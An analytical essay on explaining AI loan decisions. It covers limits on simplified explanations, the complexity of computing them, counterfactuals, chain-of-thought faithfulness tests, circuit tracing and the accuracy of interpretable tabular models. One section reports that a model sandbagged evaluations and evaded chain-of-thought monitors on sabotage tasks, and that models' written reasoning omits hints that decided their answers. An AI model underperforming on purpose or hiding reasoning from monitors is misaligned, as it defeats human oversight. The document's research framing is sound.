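Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version of Rudin's argument that a simpler model must sometimes disagree with the network. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs, called its Kolmogorov complexity, K. If f is the network, g is the explanation and K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, which is impossible because that program is shorter than the shortest program for f.

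The theorem guarantees only one disagreement between a surrogate model and the original. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, the surrogate could be wrong about a single application out of a billion, and the theorem would still hold. No one could comply with a law that required a much simpler explanation with no errors, but it's hard to see why a legislator would want that.

K is also at best a rough measure of whether a person could follow an explanation. For example, Nyrup and Robinson's traffic rule about scattered pixels was short but meaningless to people.

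Rao argues for a stronger result about models whose answers are completely random. He claims that any explanation of such a model must be wrong at least a quarter of the time unless it is almost as long as the full list of answers. This can't be right as stated, since an explanation that copied 90% of the list would be wrong at most 10% of the time. His calculation supports the claim only for explanations up to about a sixth as long as the list. But a bank trains a network because it expects to find patterns in repayment, and if the answers were random, the network would have nothing to learn.

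Rao also concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. He shows that the largest error is at least as big as the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which might be a hundredth of a point for a credit score calculated to two decimal places. But this lower limit doesn't grow with the model's complexity, so it doesn't establish his claim that the error stops being negligible once models are complex enough.

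His practical advice doesn't depend on that step. He recommends that regulators state how much error an explanation may contain, and for which purpose and which inputs, instead of demanding "full explainability". He also notes that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for one applicant and others like her. Suppose an extra $1,000 of income never changes the score by more than one point. Then "people like you score about 57" is accurate to within two points for anyone whose income is within $2,000 of hers and whose application is otherwise the same. This explanation is simple and accurate, but it doesn't tell her how to reach 60.

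### How long it takes to find an explanation

Some explanations exist but take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: decision diagrams, which include decision trees; perceptrons, which are weighted sums with a cutoff, like a scorecard; and neural networks.

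| Question | Decision diagram | Scorecard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs change the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many of the possible applications pass? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

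A question is "easy" if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is "hard" if, on assumptions nearly all computer scientists accept, no method can answer it that quickly for every model of that kind. The first question is easy for a scorecard because the bank can list the points each change would gain and start with the largest. A neural network can compute any combination of logical ANDs, ORs and NOTs, so answering a simple-looking question about its outputs may require solving a very difficult puzzle.

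The results broadly support the common view that trees and scorecards are easier to interpret than networks, but not in every respect. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision is hard even for a decision tree. Counting the applications that would pass is hard for a scorecard, although a good approximation is easy to compute for a scorecard but not for a network. Under some technical restrictions and a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues also show that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

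The papers acknowledge that these are worst-case results. A class of models counts as hard if it contains some hard examples, and the bank's own network may not be one of them. The applicant also needs only a short explanation. If there are 30 inputs and she can't be expected to change more than three, the bank has to try only 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,525 combinations. With 1,000 inputs there are about 167 million, which a computer running the network 100,000 times a second could check in under half an hour. The search becomes infeasible mainly when the number of changes is large, and few applicants could act on a list of 40 changes.

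Checking a counterfactual is easier than finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision. A bank can confirm that an applicant it refused would have passed with a steady income by running the network once with that input changed. It is harder to confirm a rule such as "we refuse everyone with two missed payments, whatever else is in the application", because the rule covers every possible combination of the other inputs and a single exception would refute it. A bank that gives such rules as reasons for a network's decisions may be unable to check whether they are true.

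Shapley values raise similar problems. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the version used for the toy model is easy to compute exactly for decision trees and linear regression but hard for several kinds of neural network. The proof for networks uses a voting problem. If a motion needs ten votes and three shareholders have five, five and one, the third can never affect the result. With many shareholders, it can be very hard to tell whether one of them is powerless. Marzouk and colleagues construct a network that imitates the vote, so anyone who could quickly compute its Shapley values could also quickly solve the voting problem.

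Some other versions of SHAP are hard to compute even for decision trees. Marzouk and colleagues note that the popular software usually computes one of the easier versions, so two banks that both say they use SHAP may be calculating different things.

Estimating a Shapley value takes much less computation than calculating it exactly. The value is an average over orders, so a bank can draw 10,000 orders at random and average over those. If scores run from 0 to 100, the standard error will be at most one point. That is precise enough to distinguish −30 from −20, but it may not satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether an input had any influence at all.

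Banks could also choose networks that are easier to analyse. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) reports that for binarized networks, a simplified type, exact Shapley values become easy to compute if designers fix both the network's width and how sparse its connections are. Limiting the number of layers is not enough. But faster computation doesn't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues found. The attributions in the toy model were exact, and the applicant still couldn't tell from them whether a steady income would get her the loan.

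### Counterfactuals and the world outside the model

A counterfactual explanation does tell her that, and the bank can give it without publishing or simplifying the model. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, the best-known advocates of this approach, argued that it could also satisfy European data-protection law. Usually, a program looks for the application closest to hers that the model would have accepted and reports the differences.

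Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, accept that such explanations have these attractions but argue that the explanations are useful only under four assumptions that people easily overlook.

The first assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the model uses income and length of employment, and the bank tells an applicant that he would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. He finds a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero, and the bank refuses him again. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, less than $5,000 might have been enough, because his length of employment would have grown in the meantime. Changing one input also changed another, as it did for the applicant who paid off her debt from her savings.

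The program also needs a way to compare changes in different inputs. Suppose the applicant could pass with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. Which is worse for him depends on how soon he needs the loan and what jobs he could get, and the training data contain neither. If the program instead compares each change with the typical variation in the data, its advice depends on the bank's other customers. If their incomes typically vary by $20,000 and their lengths of employment by four years, the income change is a quarter of the typical variation and the employment change is an eighth, so the program advises him to wait. If the bank had richer customers whose incomes typically varied by $50,000, the income change would be only a tenth, and the program would advise him to earn more, even though his own situation is the same.

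A third assumption is that acting on an explanation won't affect other parts of the applicant's life. An applicant who works more hours to qualify for a loan might lose a welfare payment or have to pay for childcare. The bank would again need a lot of private information to tailor its advice. Barocas and colleagues see a tension here, since explanations are supposed to increase people's autonomy, but the bank ends up deciding what is best for them.

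Finally, the explanation assumes a model that is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. If the bank retrains its model every few months, the new model may reject the application that the explanation described. If the model isn't monotonic, raising a normally favorable value such as income can hurt an application, so someone who was told to earn $5,000 more might earn $8,000 more and still be rejected. And many lenders also set an interest rate, so an applicant who barely qualifies may be offered a loan she can't afford.

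A bank could deal with some of these problems by giving several counterfactuals or letting applicants try out changes themselves. But each exact answer reveals a point on the boundary between approval and refusal, and ten well-chosen points are enough to reconstruct the boundary of a scorecard with ten numerical inputs. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist explanations that reveal their models in this way. Copying a network would take many more answers because its boundary is more complicated, so trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse counterfactuals for networks, where applicants need them most.

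The bank could also promise by contract to honour its advice for, say, a year. An applicant who made the change in the way the bank described would then get the loan even if the model had since changed, which no theorem about the network could guarantee.

### From one method to every requirement

None of these theorems proves that an explanation requirement is impossible to meet. Such a proof would have to show that no short, true statement about a decision serves the purpose of the rule. Bilodeau and colleagues rule out certain guarantees from complete and linear attributions, but a bank doesn't have to use those. In the second version of the toy model, where SHAP misleads the applicant, the bank could tell her, "You would have needed both a steady income and a long history." Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it three times, once for each change alone and once for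 both.

The hardness results also leave room for explanation requirements. They show that no fast method works for every network, but the law requires a bank to explain only the decisions of the network it uses. Explanations for that network may happen to be easy to compute, or the bank may have chosen a model for which they are. Legislators could therefore require banks to use such models for loans, rather than give up on explanations. How burdensome that policy would be depends on how much accuracy the banks would lose.

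Legislators can use the theorems to identify guarantees they shouldn't require. A bank can't promise that a much simpler model will match its network on every possible application, and if its network has thousands of inputs, it shouldn't have to prove that no smaller change to an application would have changed the decision. But a bank can't use the theorems as an excuse for saying that its own network is too complex to explain. That is a claim about a particular network, so the bank should be able to show which explanations it tried and how they failed.

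## Tests of whether explanations match what models do

Explanations of a network are hard to check because nobody has a true account of the network to compare them with. Researchers instead change something, such as the network's weights, an input or part of its internal activity, and see whether the explanation fits the result.

### Heat maps and rival attributions

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and co-authors ran an early check of this kind on heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image network. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. Any map that reflected this learning should then have changed completely. Some maps did, but others barely changed. A doctor who saw one of those maps outline a tumour might conclude that the network had recognised it, even though an untrained network would have produced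 much the same outline. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors later applied several popular attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to the same decisions. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked and in which direction they pushed the decision. Explanations can differ without any of them being wrong. In the two-input loan model, income got −30 or −20 depending on the reference applicant, and both figures were correct. But an interested party can make an explanation misleading, so someone other than the bank should probably run the checks.

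### Planted hints

Language models seem not to need a separate explanation program, because many of them write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Suppose a lender used one to assess applications, and it wrote "short time in job, high debt, refuse" about one applicant. This appears to give the applicant the reasons for the refusal. Unlike a LIME explanation, it comes before the decision and can affect it, but something else in the file may have affected the decision too.

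To test for this, experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer switches to C, the hint very probably made the difference, and the experimenters look for it in the working:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose working acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

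Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 and found that the working acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the source for these figures, repeats the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, but the main analysis excluded one kind that only reordered the options. The other five produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the working acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

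DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. The choice of judge certainly mattered. Young also scored the answers by searching for keywords and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models, which gave 82.6% overall. For some hints the two methods gave very different results:

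| What the hint says | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags give C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed C | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the working relied on him. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then reaches C by a strained argument, its working passes the keyword search but might fail Claude's stricter test. The stricter test matters more to an applicant, because a factor that the model mentions and sets aside may still have decided her case. But Young compared the two methods only with each other, not with human readers' judgements,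 so it's unclear how far to trust either.

A lender might also show her only the final answer. Keywords for the hint turned up in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt included an instruction to select one option but none to give reasons. Either way, a lender that passes on only the final answer may be leaving out the more informative text.

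All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites another experiment, on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds more widely, tests with misleading hints may make written reasoning look more complete than it is in ordinary use.

### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. No short text can report everything that affects a calculation spread across a whole network, and what a text does report may still be true even if it omits the hint.

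They ran the hint test on three fairly small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the cases unfaithful in every setting. They then gave those cases two other tests. The first replaces the working with three dots. If the answer changes, the working contributed to it and the case passes. More than 20% of the cases passed in many settings, and 60% passed in one. The second test adjusts the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single step of the working, and a case again passes if the answer changes. At least half of the cases that could take this test passed for one model, while another model did much worse on it than on the dots test. A single score for "faithfulness" hides these differences between tests and models.

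These results show that the working often affects the model's decision, but an applicant shouldn't find them very reassuring. Suppose her file contains a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. The model's working focuses on her short time in her job, and the model refuses her. Without the note, the working would have focused on her good income, and the model would have approved her. Replacing the working with dots changes the refusal to an approval, so the working passes the test. But it is still a rationalisation of the manager's advice, and it will lead her to defend her employment record when she should be objecting to the note.

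Zaman and Srivastava found that a model's written reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer even when it never mentions the hint. They count this against the charge that such reasoning is only rationalisation after the fact. The finding does show that the reasoning affects the answer. But for someone who wants to contest a decision, reasoning that passes on an influence without naming it may be worse than reasoning that has no effect, because it is more convincing.

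For their remaining evidence, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* switched answers would mention the hint. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, the chance was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, at least for the professor hint.

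The 90% sounds better than it is. If every attempt had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ ≈ 0.90

An applicant normally gets one explanation. Even if she got sixteen, and two mentioned the manager's note, she could not tell that those two were the ones to believe.

An incomplete explanation can be good enough for some purposes. But an explanation meant for an appeal should above all include what Taylor calls difference-makers, such as the hint that changed the answer.

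### Working that becomes harder to monitor

AI companies also use models' written reasoning to catch misbehavior. A model is monitorable to the extent that someone reading its reasoning can tell when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning, which is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to do badly on evaluations on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

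The overview gives no rates, but it says that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a blunter statement from the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

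A model's written reasoning can be good enough for a monitor, which needs only enough clues to raise an alarm, but not for the applicant, who needs to know the particular factor that counted against her. Its usefulness to either depends on how much of its reasoning the model puts into words, which depends partly on the model's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more calculation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. A lender's model could therefore pass a faithfulness test this year and fail it after an upgrade, so the lender would need to repeat the test after each upgrade.

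### Tracing the calculation

Researchers can try to follow a model's calculation instead of relying on what it writes. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed at Anthropic. Because a single unit in a network tends to respond to many unrelated things, the researchers train a substitute for part of the network. It is built from millions of "features", of which only about a hundred are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features affected one another and the output, then remove the less influential parts.

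For example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "digital", "analytics" and "group" each activate features for writing that word's first letter, and these together favour "DAG".

The simplest test Ameisen and colleagues use is to run the network with the substitute in place and see whether it predicts the same next word as the original. With their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model, the predictions matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure.

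To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute's output match the original model's exactly. The substitute could still reach that output by a different mechanism, so they also suppress features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they compared the full pattern of changes, the original and the substitute responded fairly similarly one layer after the intervention, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

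The Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. That estimate is based on the researchers' own sense of when they had understood something, and would be hard to turn into a legal standard. Other groups can at least check the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations, including Google DeepMind.

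In one case, the method failed to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked in which year the Second World War ended, picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct. This is like telling a loan applicant that the bank refused her because her application was one of those to refuse. The method treats attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier words to draw on, as fixed, so it can't explain decisions that depend mainly on that selection.

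### Words that a model doesn't write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and co-authors find, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to write that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns appear while the model processes a prompt. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

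They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step. The swap made the expected new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a broader test, they made the same swap, such as China for France, across questions about capitals, languages and so on. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. The criterion is demanding because the new answer has to be the specific one the swap predicts. But the researchers knew the intermediate step in advance, and nobody knows what steps to look for in a network that refuses loans.

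Reading the list without swapping any of its entries can be misleading. When a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared on the list for every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when researchers asked what language the passage was in, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no number appeared on the list, so it was using a count that the list didn't show. An auditor who relied on such a list could blame an irrelevant factor and miss one that affected the output.

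The list also leaves out how its words relate to each other. "Income", "debt" and "low" might describe a good applicant or a bad one. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the technique themselves.

### What low scores mean for proxy explanations

The figures of 25% for written reasoning, 50% for the substitute network and 54% for the swaps measure different things, and none comes from a loan model. This limits their force as combined evidence that explanation requirements are impractical, though someone who holds that view might cite them together. They still undermine Zerilli's view that we can take a network's reasons at face value because it has no hidden motives. The hint tests suggest that an account can omit the decisive factor without any motive to hide it.

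The figures don't show that every proxy explanation fails. A bank can test written reasoning as it would a counterfactual, by running the model on an altered application. If the reasoning cites the applicant's short time in her job, the bank can lengthen that time in a copy of the file and see whether the refusal stands, preferably several times, since a language model's answers can vary. This exposes many false reasons. Finding omitted reasons is harder, but if the file has 30 items, the bank can rerun the model 30 times, removing a different item each time, including the manager's note. These runs would still miss factors that matter only in combination.

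This makes it more sensible to treat faithfulness as a standard to meet than to treat low scores as a refutation. The standard would have to specify the test as well as the pass mark. With a 90% pass mark, written reasoning affected by Young's professor hint would pass comfortably under one scoring method and fail badly under the other.

The test would also have to be hard to game. Zaman and Srivastava worry that relying on hint tests will encourage developers to train models to mention hints rather than to report what actually influenced them. A model that listed every item in the applicant's file would never omit the decisive one, but its explanation would be useless. So the test should also penalise an explanation for citing factors that made no difference.

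The right pass mark depends on what else protects the applicant. A regulator might accept explanations that omit the decisive factor in 10% of cases if a loan officer reviews every appeal from scratch, but reject them if applicants have nothing else to rely on.

A faithfulness score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is useful. Suppose the network penalises low bank balances, but the bank wrongly tells an applicant that she was refused a loan because of missed payments. She starts keeping more money in her account to avoid missing any more, and a year later she gets the loan, so the unfaithful explanation helped her. The same explanation would have hurt an applicant who emptied her account to pay on time.

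### Whether an applicant needs the mechanism

A faithful explanation can also be unintelligible. Ameisen and colleagues say that even after they remove the less influential parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. They admit that their short accounts of the graphs simplify an understanding that was already partial, and an applicant would need an even shorter account.

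Several philosophers' accounts, written before circuit tracing existed, imply that she doesn't need the graph anyway. On Zerilli's view, a map of the network's features would be closer to a brain scan, which nobody demands of a town councillor. On Vredenburgh's, even a perfect trace of the patterns the network uses would leave out what matters most, which is whether the bank is right to use them. Tracing is more clearly useful to engineers, because it gives them what Creel calls structural transparency and could help them repair the design faults that concern Günther and Kasirzadeh.

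The mechanism could matter to her directly in at least one case, if she suspects that the network worked out her race from other data, such as where she shops. If the form has no box for race, nobody can change the entry and run the model again. Changing her shopping record wouldn't be enough to tell, because the network might use shopping for some other reason. But an auditor could look for internal activity that represents race, swap it as the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", and see whether the decision changes.

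If the swap reversed the refusal, and the auditor had checked that it altered nothing else, she would have strong evidence of discrimination. The applicant could use that finding in a complaint without seeing a graph. If the decision stayed the same, the bank couldn't claim that the test had cleared it, because swaps can fail. Between 30% and 46% of them did, even on prompts the researchers chose because they knew the intermediate step.

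## Comparisons of accuracy between explainable and opaque models

A bank that lends by scorecard can read its reason for refusing someone off the scorecard, without having to swap patterns inside a network. The usual objection is that the scorecard will make more mistakes than the network. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's 2016 description of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. London's claim that preferring readable models harms patients relies on the same premise.

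A scorecard is a restricted kind of formula, so the best scorecard can't be more accurate than the best formula overall on the records the bank used to build it. But the bank wants to predict what new applicants will do, and a more flexible formula may have fit chance patterns in the old records. On new applicants, the scorecard could be much less accurate, slightly less accurate, or more accurate than the flexible formula.

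### Why a simple model might do as well

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments. According to Hatherley and colleagues, she argues that simple models perform about as well as deep networks on such data once it has been properly prepared, and sometimes do better, because people who can read a model can see what is wrong with it. Suppose a scorecard gives extra points to applicants whose form doesn't name an employer. An analyst might discover that one branch leaves the box empty for long-standing customers, who usually repay. She can then add a column for years as a customer and retrain the model. Rudin thinks such improvements often outweigh the small differences between algorithms.

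She also relies on the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Suppose 15% of loan outcomes depend on later redundancies and illnesses that no application form could reveal. A complex model can't predict those either, so it has less of an advantage over a simple one. A model that subtracts 9.7 points for a missed payment could subtract 10 instead and change the decision only for people very near the cutoff. Another could use rent in place of income. Each such change produces another model that is nearly as good, and the more of these models there are, the more likely it is that one is short enough to read.

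A simple model may be as accurate as an opaque one, but this isn't guaranteed. If repayment depended on intricate combinations of six or seven inputs, every short formula might fail to capture them. But where the argument holds, the bank can't cite accuracy as its reason for choosing an opaque model. Some of the equally accurate models might also have approved the applicant the bank refused.

### From scorecards to pre-trained networks

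Older comparisons mostly supported Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the difference may matter a good deal to the people affected. In 2022 Andrew Bell and co-authors compared readable and opaque models on two public-policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

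The best readable models can now do more than a scorecard. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so an applicant can see how many points her income added and how many her debts subtracted. It can also learn a small grid for a pair of inputs, which lets it reproduce something a plain sum can't: in the earlier two-input loan model, a steady income and a long history together added more points than the two did separately. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models of this type lose accuracy where complicated interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

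The TabArena benchmark (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) now tests that claim on 51 datasets that represent realistic prediction tasks, selected by hand from 1,053. It rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means that one model should beat another on about 91% of datasets. In the first standings, the best neural network scored 1,569, the best boosted trees (large collections of decision trees) 1,532, and the EBM 1,292. Linear models, which include scorecards, scored 919. The EBM's developers chose the range of settings to try, so poor tuning is unlikely to have held it back.

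Since then the competition has become much stronger. A pre-trained table model is a network that has practised on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. The bank shows it past loans together with a new application, and it predicts the outcome without any further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a developer's report from May, claimed that its model beat every rival on TabArena in a single pass. By the end of October the same model stood twelfth of 99 entries in the standings that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published with a model of their own. Their results for the 38 classification datasets, the type of task closest to approving or refusing a loan, include these:

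| Entry | Type | Elo | Average rank of 99 | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Pre-trained network | 1,929 | 7.1 | 4.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | Pre-trained network | 1,626 | 21.6 | 14.0% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 39.7 | 19.3% |
| EBM | Readable curves | 1,302 | 51.6 | 22.1% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 1,070 | 74.6 | 32.1% |

LimiX-2 should beat the EBM on about 97% of datasets, but an Elo score counts wins and ignores their size. The last column reflects size better, since it gives the average percentage by which the best entry on each dataset reduced the error. For yes-or-no tasks, TabArena measures error by how often a model ranks a pair wrongly, such as by rating someone who defaulted above someone who repaid. If the best entry ranked 90% of pairs correctly, these averages would correspond to roughly 89.6% for LimiX-2, 87.6% for LightGBM, 87.2% for the EBM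 and 85.3% for the linear model.

A bank that uses boosted trees has a weak excuse for opacity, because it could probably switch to an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with little loss of accuracy. The excuse is stronger for a bank that uses one of the newest pre-trained networks. Grote warned in 2023 that the case against a trade-off between accuracy and explainability is empirical and that new types of model could refute it. Such models have now partly refuted it for tabular data.

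The result is less damaging to Rudin than the rankings suggest. She expects readable models to gain accuracy when people read them, notice something odd and repair the data, but TabArena gives every model the same columns and nobody makes such repairs. TabArena also splits each dataset at random, whereas a bank trains on last year's applicants and lends to next year's. Cheng and colleagues report on a second benchmark, BeyondArena, in which some tests train models on earlier data and have them predict later data. The leading network, Kumo-Tabular, is expected to lose to a tuned linear model on about 7% of BeyondArena's classification datasets, compared with under 1% of TabArena's. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, and BeyondArena has no EBM entry, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that the whole lead would persist in a working bank.

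Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives scores on the same ranking measure, where 1 is perfect. On a breast cancer dataset, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.852, which was higher than three tree-based models (0.773 to 0.830) but lower than a pre-trained network (0.886). On another dataset, logistic regression scored 1.000 and the same network scored 0.976.

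A bank can't easily tell in advance which interpretable model to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and short mathematical formulas usually did best at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two classes, as in lending, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which would be. The bank therefore has to try several, which can be slow because methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

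### Narrowing the gap

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes pre-trained table models as opaque and notes that most attempts to interpret them have produced post-hoc scores for each input. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds the scoring into the network, which outputs Shapley values along with its prediction. This network performed about as well as a random forest, a standard model that combines many decision trees, but less well than an ordinary pre-trained model. Its explanations would also have the problems that Bilodeau and colleagues found in Shapley values.

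Other developers try to make the model itself clearer. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data that beat the interpretable models it was tested against on nearly all datasets and matched boosted trees on two. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) searches for models that are both accurate and simple. For predicting high-ozone days from 72 measurements, it found boosted trees that were nearly as accurate as the most accurate version but used far fewer measurements and interactions. A regulator who requires "an interpretable model" would have to specify how simple a model must be to qualify.

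An opaque model can also help people build a readable one. Grote distinguishes discovering patterns from using them. A bank could train a network, investigate where it outperforms the scorecard, and find that irregular income is harmless for people with large savings. It could then add a line for this to the scorecard. How much of the network's extra accuracy the bank could gain this way would depend on whether that accuracy came from a few such patterns or from thousands of tiny ones.

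### Images, speech and language

Rudin's claim is about variables that mean something by themselves, and a single pixel doesn't. A scorecard can subtract ten points for a missed payment, but no number of points would make sense for a grey dot in the corner of an X-ray. The best systems for images, speech and language are large neural networks, and no model that people can simply read comes close to their accuracy.

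Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a decision tree, from a moderate kind that combines a deep network with readable parts. Some image models offer this kind of compromise. BagNet scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the scores, so anyone can see which patches made it answer "dog". It came close to the accuracy of the leading networks of its time on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. But it still uses a network to score each patch, and nobody can read how that network produces the scores.

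Another of Grote's examples is a program that judges whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant by comparing its edges with those of earlier cases that radiologists had marked. On a scale where 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the program about 0.07 less. Grote points out that it is unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done, so the study doesn't show how much the readable parts reduce accuracy.

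For language, recent progress has been in examining opaque networks after training, as circuit tracing does, rather than in building readable ones to replace them. A lender that used a language model to judge applicants' letters would have no readable substitute of similar ability. The lender could stop using the letters, or have the model extract a few facts for a scorecard to weigh. With the scorecard, an applicant could check the facts and the weights, but not how the model had read her letter.

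### What one percentage point costs

Suppose a bank's network decides 85% of 10,000 loan applications correctly and its best readable model decides 84%. The readable model makes 1,600 mistakes instead of 1,500. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,600 are refusals of people who would have repaid, and 600 are loans to people who default. Nobody appeals against being given a loan, so explanations can help correct only the refusals. To close the gap, appeals would have to correct 100 more mistakes with the readable model than with the network, which equals one in ten of the readable model's wrongful refusals.

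Some people who win their appeals will fail to repay. If one in five does, every five successful appeals correct four mistakes and add one, so the bank needs about 167 extra successful appeals for the two systems to make equally many mistakes. The bank might still object. If a wrongful refusal costs it $1,000 in lost interest and a default costs it $8,000, it would gain about $134,000 from those appeals and lose about $267,000. The readable system would then be better for applicants but worse for the bank.

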